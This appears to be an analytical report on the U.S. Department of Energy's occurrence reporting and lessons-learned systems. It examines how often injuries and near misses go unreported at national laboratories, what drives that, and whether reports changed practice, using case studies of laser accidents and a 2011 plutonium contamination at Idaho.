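In November 2025, DOE headquarters listed four items about roll-up doors from three sites together in *ORPS Group 10* (2025), a summary of reports filed as management concerns or near misses. Y-12 had reported a near miss with a door in 2019, and Lawrence Livermore had reported in 2020 that pieces of a door's mechanism fell to the ground while somebody was operating it by hand. The other two items were lessons that the Savannah River Site's liquid waste contractor had posted on OPEXShare, one about a door that fell freely and one about precautions for roll-up doors.

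This lesson should be easy to share, because many sites have roll-up doors and an inspection costs little. But DOE does not say publicly whether Livermore had seen Y-12's report, or whether any site inspected its doors after reading the lessons from Savannah River.

Berkeley Lab's local process suggests what would happen next. According to the laboratory's *Lessons Learned*, any employee can enter an outside lesson in its database, send it for review and approval, and choose which groups receive it. An expert can also ask for a lesson to be linked to a hazard in Activity Manager, the laboratory's work-planning software. Someone would then have to find out whether the laboratory has similar doors, and either inspect them or conclude that nothing needs doing.

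The link to work planning is probably the most useful part. An emailed lesson about roll-up doors is easy to miss among other messages, and its reader may not work on such a door for years. If the lesson is attached to the hazard in work planning, it can reach the person planning the job.

### Reading a lesson and acting on it

Good figures on the use of OPEXShare are hard to find. DOE's public descriptions of the platform cover who may register, but not how many people have registered or how many lessons they read. The lessons cited in the 2025 summary have item numbers up to 41,323, which gives a rough idea of the platform's size. If DOE numbers items in order from one, the platform has had at most some tens of thousands of items. That total would include product recalls, training material and safety alerts as well as lessons, and DOE may have skipped some numbers.

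Even good readership figures would not show whether the lessons prevented anything. OPEXShare's likes and its list of popular items measure interest, and a well-written story about a spectacular accident will attract more of it than a dull one about a breaker label. A better measure would be the number of potentially relevant lessons for which a site recorded a decision, either that the lesson does not apply there and why, that an existing control already covers it, or that the site will make specific changes by a set date. Of the documents in the 2026 order, only the Level 1 notice requires something close to such a record.

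Counting only the changes made would also be misleading, because a site that reads a lesson carefully and finds that it already has the right control has used the lesson well without changing anything.

### Finding patterns in management concerns

Headquarters can see when the same small problem turns up at many sites, which no single site can. The 2025 summary covers fiscal years 2018 to 2025, when sites filed 7,462 occurrence reports. Of these, 1,964 (26%) came under Group 10, the criteria that depend most on a manager's judgement. They included 1,397 management concerns, 558 near misses and 17 cases of likely public concern. These add up to eight more than the Group 10 total, probably because some reports met two criteria.

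DOE analysed occurrence reports in two ways. In the first, headquarters staff read new reports each weekday and attach keywords from a list of more than 140. The most common main subjects were conduct of operations (536 reports) and near misses (524). About half of the conduct-of-operations reports involved staff not following a procedure, and more than a third of the near misses involved subcontractors.

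Just under a third of the near misses carried the keyword "Personnel Error". By the reasoning in DOE's handbook on human error, this count does little to show what to fix. DOE acknowledges that the count also depends on how the sites wrote their reports.

The second method used software that groups reports containing similar words. Analysts picked out nine areas, searched for reports resembling each, and estimated whether the numbers were rising or falling:

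| Area | Similar reports | Estimated trend |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination or waste | 159 | Decreasing |
| Fume hoods | 121 | Increasing |
| Lockout of electrical equipment | 120 | Stable |
| Fire safety | 116 | Increasing |
| Vehicle safety | 108 | Decreasing |
| Electrical work, conduct of operations | 108 | Stable |
| Dropped items and falls | 106 | Increasing |
| Lifting operations | 91 | Increasing |
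| Doors | 82 | Decreasing |

These figures are too rough to treat as measurements, but they can suggest what to follow up. DOE warns that the search misses some related reports and includes some unrelated ones. The areas also overlap. The search terms for fume hoods include "fire", "alarm" and "smoke", so a small laboratory fire could count under two headings. The terms for doors include "truck", "forklift" and "elevator", so the decrease in that row may be unrelated to roll-up doors.

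DOE then searched OPEXShare for the same terms and listed two lessons for each area. This is useful because a manager who sees that lifting problems are rising can go straight to what other sites learned about cranes. DOE's recommendations were much less specific. It encouraged sites to report more, share the trends and put resources where the clusters are, but did not ask anyone to inspect a crane or a hood. Nobody has to reply to the document, because it is an Operating Experience Summary.

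### Why lessons fail to travel

The simplest problem is volume. Sites filed about 930 occurrence reports a year over those eight years. If a coordinator took ten minutes to read each one, the reports alone would take nearly four working weeks a year, not counting OPEXShare lessons and headquarters notices. Most of the reports would concern equipment the coordinator's site does not have. Filtering by keyword saves time, but it works only if the author and the reader describe the hazard in the same way.

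Many lessons are also too vague to act on. Some of the titles DOE lists identify something to check, such as "Simple Lockout/Tagout Installed on Wrong Breaker" and one about the failure of a cable that holds up a fume hood's sash. "Be Vigilant in Parking Lot Safety" does not, though the full lesson may. Managers cannot verify vigilance the way they can verify a cable inspection.

Others are specific but hard for outsiders to understand. "Cell Cover #24 Disengaged from Yoke over SEFT (SRMC)" is presumably clear at Savannah River, but a crane operator in Illinois might need that lesson and not recognize it. The person who decides whether a lesson is relevant elsewhere works at the site where the event happened and may know little about other sites' equipment. Lessons often cite the occurrence report, where readers can look for the missing context, but a private user who can open the lesson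 may not have access to ORPS.

Review before publication can remove detail too. DOE's contractors have to keep classified information out, and lawyers may want to read a draft if the event could lead to an injury claim or an enforcement case. A frank account of what managers overlooked is useful to other sites but could harm the contractor that publishes it, so the safest edit is often to replace it with a reminder to follow procedures. How often this happens is unknown.

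Sites also have little incentive to share lessons. The site that writes a lesson does the work, takes the legal risk and has already had the accident, while the benefit goes to other sites, which may never mention it.

All of these problems are harder to see because no one has to respond to a lesson. If a coordinator ignores one, headquarters cannot tell whether it was vague, irrelevant or buried in the inbox, and the author never learns if it was unclear. The old Safety Bulletins avoided this by requiring an answer even from sites where the problem did not exist. DOE could realistically require answers to a dozen reports a year, but not to 930.

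## How much goes unreported, and why?

Nobody knows how many reportable events at DOE sites never reach ORPS. Auditors have measured underreporting only for injuries. An injury usually leaves a second record, such as a clinic note or a compensation claim, that auditors can compare with the official log. Near misses and skipped procedures rarely leave a second record, so the evidence that they go unreported comes from accident investigations, testimony to Congress and patterns in the reports.

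### What a report can cost, and what it can earn

The Atomic Energy Act lets DOE fine contractors for breaking its nuclear safety rules if the government indemnifies them against nuclear accidents, according to the Department of Energy's *Safety and Security Enforcement Process Overview* (2021). GAO's *Nuclear And Worker Safety* (2007), a review of the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories, reports eight citations against Los Alamos and Livermore since 2000, with penalties of nearly $4 million. For most of that period, federal law exempted the University of California, which ran both laboratories, from paying. In February 2007, DOE also gained the power to fine contractors up to $70,000 a day for breaking ordinary worker safety rules.

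DOE uses lower penalties to encourage contractors to report their own violations. In 2017, it described reporting to its Noncompliance Tracking System as voluntary. Under its nuclear enforcement policy, DOE can cut the base penalty by up to half for a contractor that finds a violation itself and reports it promptly. DOE later amended that policy, in *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities; General Statement of Enforcement Policy*, to add sections on self-identification and on "self-disclosing events", in which an accident brings the violation to light.

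Whether the discount is large enough to encourage reporting depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the fine for a violation is $100,000, halved for contractors that report themselves. If DOE fined every contractor that reported itself, a contractor that cared only about money would stay silent unless it saw at least a 50% chance of discovery. If DOE fined only one self-reported violation in ten, reporting would cost $5,000 on average, and a 5% chance of discovery would be enough reason to report.

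DOE encourages contractors to expect lenient treatment. According to its *Enforcement Program Information and Training* page, DOE's guidance describes assessment and corrective action processes that make an investigation less likely. Contractors can also argue for leniency at an enforcement conference, a meeting with DOE's enforcement staff before they decide on a penalty, and EFCOG's *Contractor Participation in Enforcement Conferences* advises them on how to prepare. Lying is riskier, because DOE's 2007 overview treats intentional misrepresentation as a separate category. But public cases in which DOE fined a contractor simply for a late or missing occurrence report are hard to find, so a contractor that doesn't report a minor event probably doesn't expect a fine.

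The fee that a contractor earns on top of its costs may matter more than fines. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of Energy Contractor Occupational Injury and Illness Reporting Practices* (1997) noted that DOE considered injury rates when it rated contractors and set their fees. A 1993 audit had concluded that DOE overpaid one Hanford contractor, Kaiser Engineers, by up to $300,000 because DOE relied on the company's own understated injury figures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, observed in 1990 that several DOE contractors also gave managers or supervisors awards that depended on the number of recorded injuries.

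DOE was still tying contractors' rewards to safety in 2007. The Los Alamos contract offered extra fee for lower rates of illness and injury. Sandia's contractor could earn an additional year on its contract, but failed to do so in 2005, mainly because of safety problems. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which wrote these terms, hoped they would make contractors more accountable, but also told GAO that rewards for fewer accidents could instead lead to underreporting.

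Contractor fees can also encourage accurate reporting instead of low numbers if somebody checks the records. In 2020 DOE reduced the fee of its cleanup contractor at Oak Ridge, partly because of how the company had classified injuries.

Work stoppages may also discourage reporting, because they affect people who had nothing to do with the event. In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos suspended nearly all work after an alarm over classified storage media and a laser accident that permanently injured a student's eye. GAO estimated that the ten-month shutdown cost $121 million to $370 million in lost productivity. Many Los Alamos scientists blamed the director, attacked him on a blog and petitioned for his removal. Livermore stopped work at its plutonium facility in January 2005, and the facility took 16 months to return to full operation. Staff who lived through these shutdowns could reasonably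 conclude that reporting a problem can stop everyone's research.

The effect of publicity on reporting is harder to judge. When DOE published final reports, managers who expected a local newspaper to read one had a reason to keep it short or not file it. Now that DOE restricts access, managers have less reason to fear publicity, but outsiders can no longer notice when an accident they know about is missing from the database.

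Workers also need to know that they can speak up without losing their jobs. A federal regulation forbids DOE contractors to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns. The ban is an enforceable DOE nuclear safety requirement when the activity concerns nuclear safety (eCFR), so DOE can treat retaliation in those cases as a safety violation.

At Los Alamos, the protection often seems to have come late. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), the subcommittee chairman, Ed Whitfield, described the case of Joe Gutierrez, who worked in the laboratory's audits division and testified in 2000 that he had suffered retaliation for revealing breaches of the Clean Air Act. The Department of Labor ruled in his favour, and the University of California's lawyers appealed several times and lost. Whitfield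 said that honest employees who discovered procurement fraud and theft had also suffered retaliation, and that he expected more of it. A colleague who watched the Gutierrez case would have learned that the law protected employees who reported problems, but that enforcing that protection could take a long time.

### Injury logs against medical records

Under OSHA's rules, a work injury is "recordable" if it requires medical treatment beyond first aid, restricts the person's work or keeps them at home. Contractors list recordable injuries in an OSHA log and report them to DOE's injury database, the Computerized Accident/Incident Reporting System. If a contractor classes a torn ligament as first aid, the injury appears in neither.

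The 1997 audit is the most thorough public check. Auditors picked 237 injuries and illnesses from 1995 at Livermore and Savannah River and read the medical or compensation files for each. They concluded that contractors had wrongly classified 111 of them, or 47%, as minor or unrelated to work. Livermore had recorded one employee's injury from moving pine trees at work as a first-aid case, although the employee needed nerve surgery and received disability pay for 102 days.

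The 47% applies only to the cases reviewed. The auditors chose these by judgement rather than at random, and they warned against projecting the result to either site. They also seem to have looked only at cases that contractors had classed as minor, so they would have found injuries classed as too minor but not ones classed as too serious. The table shows how much the selection of cases matters in this and other checks.

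| Site and period | How checkers chose the cases | Cases checked | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore, 1995 | Auditors' judgement | 144 | 85 (59%) |
| Savannah River, 1995 | Auditors' judgement | 93 | 26 (28%) |
| Savannah River, main contractor, 1995 | DOE's "smart sample" of first-aid cases | 22 | 8 (36%) |
| Idaho, construction subcontractors, 1996 review | First-aid cases | 14 | 4 (29%) |
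| Livermore, January to October 1996 | Laboratory's own recheck of its cases | About 600 | 67 (11%) |
| Hanford, one contractor, 2000 to March 2003 | Compensation claims against the log | 157 recordable cases | 8 missing (5%) |
| Oak Ridge cleanup contractor, fiscal 2016 to 2020 | Not stated | 20 | 19 (95%) |

Livermore's recheck of about 600 cases probably comes closest to showing an ordinary error rate, although the laboratory was checking its own work and the 600 may include injuries it had already reported. Most rows give the percentage of checked cases that contractors had misclassified, but the Hanford row gives the percentage of all recordable injuries that were missing from the log, which is the figure a safety manager needs.

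Livermore's 1995 figures allow a rough estimate on the same basis. The laboratory logged 393 injuries and illnesses that year, and the auditors found 85 that it should have logged but had not. If the two groups do not overlap, the laboratory missed 85 of 478, or 18%. The true share could be higher, because the auditors read only 144 files. Livermore also had 704 compensation claims that year, but the difference between 704 and 393 does not measure missing reports, because a claim can concern a minor injury.

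The auditors blamed poor communication and misread rules. Clinics often failed to tell the people who kept the log about surgery, prescriptions or work restrictions. OSHA presumes that an injury on the employer's premises is related to work unless the employer can show otherwise, but Savannah River's contractors reversed this rule. They classed a labourer's back pain as private because he had lifted bundles of newspapers at the weekend, although he had signed a statement that the injury did not happen at home. They attributed a security officer's chest pains to his diet and exercise, although the pains had started during a fitness run that his job required. These mistakes could have happened without any intent to deceive, but a contractor paid for low injury rates had little reason to look for them.

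DOE did not look for unreported injuries either. An official at the field office responsible for Livermore knew of no review by that office of the laboratory's injury reporting. OSHA had already found reporting faults at about half of the DOE facilities it reviewed in 1990. At one, the true rate of lost-workday injuries was three times the reported rate. At another, three contractors had failed to record 120 cases in six months.

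The DOE Office of Inspector General's 2004 *Report on the Department's Reporting of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* compared DOE's database with the logs of ten contractors and found discrepancies at nine. The main contractor in Idaho had recorded 463 days away from work in 2002, while DOE's database showed 166. Some of the errors made the database's count too high. One Oak Ridge contractor's log showed 101 days away in the same year, while DOE's database showed 146.

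These differences reflect data handling more than a failure to report injuries. The contractors had recorded the injuries, and DOE sometimes lost the records. The Idaho office found a case missing and resubmitted it in April 2003, but DOE did not correct the database until February 2004. The auditors did not read medical records this time, so they could not have found the kind of misclassification that auditors found in 1997. DOE's managers replied that the auditors had overstated the importance of the errors and that the errors would not materially affect judgements about safety.

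The 19 errors in 20 cases come from a dispute over who decides what counts as an injury. URS|CH2M Oak Ridge (UCOR) was cleaning up a former uranium enrichment plant when somebody told the inspector general's hotline that the company was falsifying injury records to earn higher fees. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegation Regarding Contractor Misrepresentation on Occupational Safety and Health Administration Documentation* (2022) concluded that the evidence did not support the fraud allegation and that low injury figures had never raised the company's fee. But DOE's safety office had already reviewed some of UCOR's cases and judged almost all of them misclassified. The log listed one of them as first aid when, under DOE's rules, it was a recordable injury with lost workdays.

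DOE had told UCOR at least three times since 2017 to correct its records. The company changed DOE's database as instructed but refused to change its OSHA log, arguing that the law makes the employer responsible for that decision. It also declined to record injuries to its subcontractors' employees. For years, DOE and UCOR both knew that the same injury could be described differently in the two official records.

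Subcontractors come up repeatedly in these cases. In 1996, DOE found that the main contractor's records in Idaho were acceptable but its construction subcontractors' records were unreliable. Some cleanup companies with "privatization" contracts did not have to report injuries to DOE until it began changing those contracts in 2003. Some visitors and University of California students are also exempt from Berkeley Lab's procedure for occurrence reports. For a count to be complete, someone has to report for every person on the site, regardless of who employs them.

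The records used to check an injury log can also be wrong. ISHN's *Many injury/illness records are not reliable, according to government study* describes a GAO survey in which more than a third of health practitioners said they had been pressured to undertreat injuries so that the employer would not have to record them. The survey covered American workplaces in general, not DOE's specifically. At Hanford, inspector general auditors who examined workers' compensation reported a perception of intimidation, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog Finds Faults with Hanford Workers' Comp* (2018). If workers are afraid to file claims and practitioners feel pressure to undertreat, comparing the log with clinic notes and claims will miss some errors.

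DOE's later assessments of injury recordkeeping have been more favorable. The Department of Energy (2019) reported that most of the sites it assessed had effectively implemented many parts of their programs. The Department of Energy (2025) praised the Pantex weapons plant in Texas for a digital system that shows the current status of each case and keeps records that auditors can check. That system addresses the communication failure that the 1997 auditors described, but the praise does not show how often injury records are wrong.

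All these checks concern injury records. No comparable audit exists for ORPS, and the results do not carry over to it directly. The injuries in ORPS are mainly more serious ones, which are harder to overlook. But ORPS also covers many events that hurt nobody, and these produce no clinic visit, injury claim or absence from work that could contradict the official account.

### What came out late at Los Alamos

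An incident at Los Alamos shows how events that injure no one can go unreported. GAO described two employees who got electric shocks several times over four days while running a generator-powered winch. They kept working and reported the shocks only after the winch broke down. If it had lasted until the job ended, DOE might never have learned of the shocks. The employees may not have thought they were hiding anything, since the shocks had not stopped the job.

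Other problems came to light only when someone looked for them. During the 2004 shutdown the laboratory examined itself and, by Whitfield's account, identified almost 4,000 issues that needed correction. Most would not have met a criterion for an occurrence report, because a missing document or an unclear procedure is seldom an event. But the number shows that managers had learned little through the laboratory's normal channels, or had done little about what they learned.

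Workers have less reason to report a problem when they see that nothing happens after a warning. In 2003 Don Brown, a contract employee hired to look for gaps in quality control, reported that the laboratory had no program for inspecting tanks. Representative Bart Stupak told the hearing that managers had dropped the program years earlier and chosen to repair tanks when they broke. In March 2005 three workers repairing a leaking tank were exposed to plutonium. The laboratory then told Brown that an inspection program existed, while the accident investigators recommended that the laboratory create one.

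*Los Alamos Security Reports in Question* (2000), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, described an inspector general's finding that the laboratory's security self-assessments might have been inaccurate because managers were pressing for better results. The finding concerned the protection of secrets, not accidents, but the same motive would apply to accident reporting.

Los Alamos's injury figures after the shutdown can be read in two ways. The laboratory recorded 217 OSHA-recordable events in 2004 and 160 in 2007. The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE) attributed the drop partly to a smaller workforce, since the rate had hardly changed, at 20.4 per 1,000 workers in 2005, 20.7 in 2006 and 19.9 in 2007. In 2008 the rate fell 40%, to 11.9.

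ORISE linked the decline to the laboratory's preparations for Star status in DOE's Voluntary Protection Program, an award for sites with strong safety programs. Preparing for an award can make people work more safely, but it can also make managers more likely to class a sprain as first aid. The laboratory also earned money under its contract for lower injury rates in the same period. Some of the improvement may well have been real, but determining how much would require checking the clinic's files.

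### The Safety Board's warning about the 2017 order

Events can also go unreported because nobody has to report them. DOE deleted some requirements when it rewrote its occurrence reporting order in January 2017. *Review of Revised DOE Order 232.2A* (Owen and Minnema, 2017), by two staff members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, raised safety concerns about the deletions. In May the board voted on a letter to the Secretary of Energy about the order. Its chairman, Sean Sullivan, voted against the letter, calling it an "unwarranted intrusion" into how the secretary ran his department (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, *Board Letter on DOE Order 232.2A on Occurrence Reporting*, 2017).

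Another member, Santos, wanted to go further and proposed an amendment asking DOE to explain, before it implemented the order, how it would keep safety and oversight from getting worse (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2017). Santos argued that the deletions "could lead to less discipline toward nuclear safety".

The Department of Energy (2017) replied to Sullivan by letter on 11 October, ten days after the order took effect. DOE acknowledged that the board had listed seven areas where the board thought the changes had significantly weakened reporting and impeded oversight. It defended the revision as a deliberate effort by a team drawn from across the department.

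DOE counted 814 reports in fiscal 2018, the first year under the new order, about a quarter fewer than the yearly average of 1,105 for 2012 to 2016. The number climbed to 1,104 by fiscal 2023. Much of the initial drop could have come from the narrower rules. Events that no criterion covers are not underreported in the strict sense, but a board trying to judge the safety of a plutonium plant still lacks information about them.

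The board has since lost much of its capacity to check. By November 2025 it had only one member left, who told DOE that the board would remain active, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB plans to remain active safety monitor, it stresses in DOE letter* (2025).

### One near miss for every two injuries

The best recent figures on what does get reported are DOE's totals for fiscal 2022 to 2025:

| Fiscal year | All reports | High | Low | Informational | Injuries and exposures | Near misses |
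|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 947 | 81 | 538 | 328 | 129 | 74 |
| 2023 | 1,104 | 97 | 637 | 370 | 152 | 78 |
| 2024 | 1,059 | 94 | 636 | 329 | 162 | 67 |
| 2025 | 917 | 97 | 498 | 322 | 136 | 69 |
| Total | 4,027 | 369 | 2,309 | 1,349 | 579 | 288 |

The last two columns count reports filed under particular criteria, which are also counted under the three levels. Sites filed 288 reports of near misses and 579 of occupational injuries and exposures, or about one near miss for every two injuries or exposures. The yearly ratio ranged from 0.41 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2022.

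Most people who work in safety would expect near misses to outnumber injuries. Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an insurance company, estimated in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. His data have not survived and his ratio has many critics, but in common experience objects fall near people more often than on them. If sites had ten qualifying near misses for each reported injury, ORPS would hold only one in twenty of those near misses.

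The obvious explanation for unreported events is that workers stay silent. A near miss is easy to ignore because nobody needs treatment, the job is on schedule, and the person who knows most about it may have made the mistake. Workers sometimes ignore even repeated shocks, as they did with the winch at Los Alamos.

But the narrow definition of a near miss, which counts an event only if luck, not a barrier, prevented the injury, must account for part of the gap. Sites file many other close calls among the 791 hazardous energy reports or the 750 management concerns. Even if all of these reports were near misses, which they certainly are not, the total would be 1,829, or about three for every injury. That is six times the published ratio but still far below Heinrich's.

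The definition also raises the count. DOE explains that some events reported under the near-miss criterion did cause an injury, but one too minor to meet the injury criteria. So fewer than 288 were close calls in the everyday sense.

GAO's older figures are consistent with the idea that definitions affect the ratio of near misses to injuries. From 2004 to mid-2007, the three weapons laboratories reported 97 injuries that needed off-site medical attention and more than 150 electrical and mechanical near misses, or at least 1.5 near misses per injury. Their reporting rules classified electrical near misses as near misses. GAO's injury figure is also narrower than the one in ORPS, so the fall in the ratio from 1.5 to 0.5 does not prove that people have become less willing to report.

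Sites may also have recorded near misses and kept them in local systems, as the 2017 order lets program offices allow for Informational events. If an office had kept all its near misses local, its count would be zero. None of the eight program offices in DOE's figures for fiscal 2018 to 2025 has a zero, although their shares differ:

| Program office | All reports | Near misses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
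| Environmental Management (cleanup) | 2,468 | 220 | 8.9% |
| Nuclear Energy | 520 | 42 | 8.1% |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | 3,321 | 208 | 6.3% |
| Science | 881 | 38 | 4.3% |

The Office of Science has the lowest near-miss share of the eight offices, about half that of the cleanup program. Its laboratories may keep more near misses in local systems. They might also have fewer cranes and demolition crews, or scientists might be less likely than construction workers to regard a close call as an event. If the Office of Science had matched the cleanup program's share, it would have filed about 40 more near misses over eight years. A Heinrich-style ratio would imply thousands more, so if thousands are missing from the central database, the gap between these two offices accounts for few of them.

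The definition certainly lowers the ratio, and local systems probably lower it somewhat further. How much goes unreported even locally depends on what the local systems contain, which DOE has not published.

### Telling a safe site from a silent one

The number of reports from a site is the number of reportable events multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose one laboratory has 50 events in a year and reports 80% of them, and another has 100 and reports 40%. Both file 40 reports, so the totals don't show that the second laboratory had twice as many events.

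Trends in report counts have the same weakness. If the second laboratory has 80 events the next year and its staff report 60% of them, it files 48 reports. To its managers this will look like a 20% rise in accidents, even though work has become safer and staff more candid. If those managers earn a bonus for a lower count, they will lose it despite these improvements.

DOE cautions against ranking its program offices by their total reports and recommends adjusting the counts for hours worked, property value or funding before comparing organizations. These adjustments account for differences in size and activity, and would probably explain part of the seasonal pattern: sites filed 904 reports in the first quarters of the four fiscal years and 1,103 in the fourth quarters. But adjusting for hours can't correct for events that people knew about and didn't report.

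The mix of reports is a somewhat better guide to underreporting than the total. A serious injury or a declared emergency is hard to conceal, so the number of High reports should depend less on candour than the number of lesser ones. Between fiscal 2024 and 2025 the total fell by 142, or 13%, while High reports rose from 94 to 97. Safer work would normally reduce both, so the drop could reflect underreporting, but more than half of it came from reports of degraded safety equipment at nuclear facilities, which fell by 84. With only about a hundred High reports a year, a change of ten or so could also be chance.

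Some High reports, such as one about a mild shock from a frayed cord, depend heavily on candour. This kind of check works best with outcomes that outsiders also see, such as ambulance calls.

The Group 10 criteria rely on a manager's judgement, so DOE suggests that the number of reports under them may indicate trends in reporting culture. These made up 19% of reports from the fossil energy office in fiscal 2018 to 2025 and 59% of those from the office that looks after closed sites. But the second figure is based on only 27 reports in eight years. A high share could also mean that a site is very open about small things or that it has little else to report.

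The Department of Energy's *Occurrence Reporting Quality* (2007) page says that analysis of ORPS data "is only as good as the information that goes into the system". To find out whether a low count means few incidents or poor reporting, managers have to read clinic files, walk through the workshops and ask people what went wrong last month.

### What no study has measured

No public study has estimated what share of reportable occurrences reaches ORPS, for any of the ten groups of criteria. Several narrower questions are open as well:

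- How many near misses DOE workers see and do not report. An anonymous survey could give a first estimate.
- How many Informational events sites hold in their local issues management systems.
- Whether sites whose fees depend on injury rates report fewer injuries than similar sites whose fees do not, once auditors have corrected the logs.
- Whether reporting changed when DOE stopped giving the public access to full reports.
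- How long events wait between the moment a worker notices something and the moment that the facility enters as the time of discovery.

The unreported share can be estimated. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can be applied to two lists of accidents. Suppose a laboratory's clinic treated 40 people for electric shocks in a year, ORPS lists 50 shocks at the same site, and 20 appear on both lists. ORPS then includes half of the shocks the clinic treated. If it also includes half of those the clinic did not treat, there were about 100 shocks in total, and about 30 are on neither list.

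The method assumes that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other. At a DOE site it usually does, because a supervisor who sends someone to the clinic is also more likely to call the Facility Manager. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate of the total too low, so the calculation would give a laboratory a likely minimum for the number of shocks it had missed. To do the same for near misses, the laboratory would first have to create a second list, for example by having an observer record close calls on a sample of jobs.

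## Did the reports change how work is done?

There is little public evidence that occurrence reports made DOE's laboratories safer. The evidence that managers failed to act on warnings is stronger, but most of it comes from accident investigations and reviews of known problems.

### A test for changed practice

Reports have changed practice if four conditions hold:

1. Somebody found a hazard or a pattern in them.
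2. Somebody changed equipment, procedures or training as a result.
3. Similar events then became rarer or milder.
4. Nothing else explains the improvement equally well.

Ruling out other explanations is the hardest part. Suppose a site has five accidents in one year because electricians open the wrong breaker. It relabels its breakers and has one such accident the next year. The labels may have helped, but managers acted after an unusually bad year, and the next would probably have been better anyway. The electrical project may also have ended, or electricians may have stopped reporting. To separate these explanations, an analyst would need a comparison, such as a similar site that kept its old labels.

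### Sandia's laser reports

The Department of Energy's *Analysis of Laser Safety Occurrences* (October 2011) examined the 31 laser events that 13 sites had reported to ORPS since January 2005. DOE labelled the analysis informal and open to revision. Sandia National Laboratories had filed the most reports, five between 2005 and 2009, but it filed none from then until early September 2011.

The drop could be a success for reporting. Three of Sandia's five reports came in 2009 and concerned people who had deliberately bypassed the interlocks on laser welders, which shut off the beam when, for example, somebody opens a door. Three such reports in a year would show a manager a clear problem to fix. But DOE does not describe any action at Sandia or explain the drop, so only the first and third conditions have any support.

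Chance is a plausible explanation for Sandia filing no reports in those twenty months. If its underlying rate was one report a year throughout, it still had about a 19% chance of filing none. The other 12 sites on DOE's list averaged about 0.3 reports a year each, and at that rate a site would have a 58% chance of filing none. Sandia also stands out only because it had the highest count, and the highest count in any group is likely to fall.

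Sandia's reporting could also have changed. Across all the sites, 26 of the 31 laser reports used the management-concern criterion, so a new manager with a narrower idea of what counts as a concern could bring Sandia's number to zero without any change in how people worked. People who bypass an interlock on purpose also have a good reason not to report it.

Sandia's laser reports also probably did not stop because the whole laboratory had become more careful. After a fire and explosion there in 2011, the National Nuclear Security Administration cited the contractor for seven violations, including failures in hazard assessment, training and pressure safety (*Preliminary Notice of Violation*, 2014). These violations are only weak evidence about laser welders in particular.

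### Eye injuries before and after DOE's notices

The same analysis contains a more likely success, which DOE does not discuss. From 2001 to 2004, sites reported five laser accidents that burned someone's retina, and one victim lost the central vision in one eye. DOE published an Operating Experience Summary article in 2004 about people who were not wearing protective eyewear, and another in 2005. It also issued a special report after counting seven laser accidents from 2001 to 2005, which it blamed on poor training, weak internal oversight, the conduct of laser safety officers and failure to wear protective equipment.

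From 2005 to September 2011, sites reported only two retinal burns. In January 2005, a person at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory was burned after taking off their eye protection while the laser was running. In 2009, a person at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center was burned while not wearing eye protection. Sites reported two other injuries in that period, burns to a technician's fingers and to someone's neck. DOE's table lists the source of the neck burn as an ultraviolet illuminator.

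DOE found a pattern and acted on it, and the injury it had warned about became rarer, but the numbers are small. If the true rate never changed, there is about a 7% chance that two or fewer of the seven burns would fall in the later period. That chance drops to about 1.5% if the January 2005 accident counts as "before", because the special report had not yet come out, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on one accident.

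Other changes happened at the same time:

- Los Alamos suspended nearly all its work in 2004, partly because of a student's laser injury. Every laboratory with lasers would have heard about the shutdown.
- DOE gained the power to fine contractors under its worker safety rule in 2007. The rule includes the national laser safety standard.
- The number of lasers in use may have changed. In 2011 a contractors' group was still collecting data on how many there were.

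The notices may well have prevented some injuries, but the fines or the shutdown could have done the same. The message about eyewear was already in DOE's lessons database, in two lessons from spring 1999, one from Los Alamos and one from Sandia, both titled "Failure to Wear Eye Protection Results in Laser Eye Burn". If a notice made the difference in 2005, it's unclear why the same lesson had not worked in 1999.

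DOE's record on interlocks is less encouraging. Eleven of the 31 reports involved a bypassed or faulty interlock. In April 2011, two years after Sandia's three cases, a safety technician at Berkeley Lab walked into a room to post a sign while a high-power laser was running. The door was unlocked and the warning light was off. The interlock had begun to malfunction several weeks earlier, and staff had operated for a time with part of it bypassed. Researchers wearing goggles told the technician to leave, and he was not hurt. The following month, a graduate student at Stanford noticed a red beam on his sleeve in a laboratory where all beams should have been enclosed. Operators had removed a safety shutter without a proper work plan.

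Staff at Berkeley Lab and Stanford may never have seen Sandia's reports, or may have read them without seeing a connection between a laser welder and an optics experiment, so this evidence doesn't prove that they ignored the reports.

### Idaho, 2011: a warning that managers received twice

On 8 November 2011, workers at Idaho National Laboratory were repackaging plutonium fuel plates left over from a closed research reactor. Two storage containers had unusual labels suggesting that something might be wrong with the plates inside. In one, the workers found a plate wrapped in plastic and tape. When they tried to remove the wrapping, plutonium escaped and contaminated 16 people.

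DOE appointed an independent board, which concluded that the accident was preventable. In the Department of Energy's *Plutonium Contamination in the Zero Power Physics Reactor Facility* (2012), the board traces the missed chances back over decades:

- On the day of the accident, a Suspect Fuel Log was in the building. Before 1992, staff had recorded damaged plates in it and labelled the containers to match. Neither the workers nor their managers knew what the log contained.
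- In 2010 a new director of nuclear operations received a white paper about the plates and took no action.
- In 2009 managers had received the same paper from the chairman of the site's own safety review committee. He described his past experience with the plates and recommended safer ways to handle them.
- In 2004 and 2005, responsibility for the site passed to another DOE program office and a new contractor, and knowledge of the old handling practices got lost.

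The facility's safety analysis assumed that damaged plates were unlikely, which supported using a ventilated hood instead of a sealed glovebox. The board reviewed the records and found that damage was more common than assumed. DOE and the contractor had reviewed the analysis every year without catching the error.

Managers who read the white paper could have started a formal review of whether the safety analysis was still adequate, but they did not think it was necessary. The review would have required someone to compare the paper with the records, and could have led to an occurrence report.

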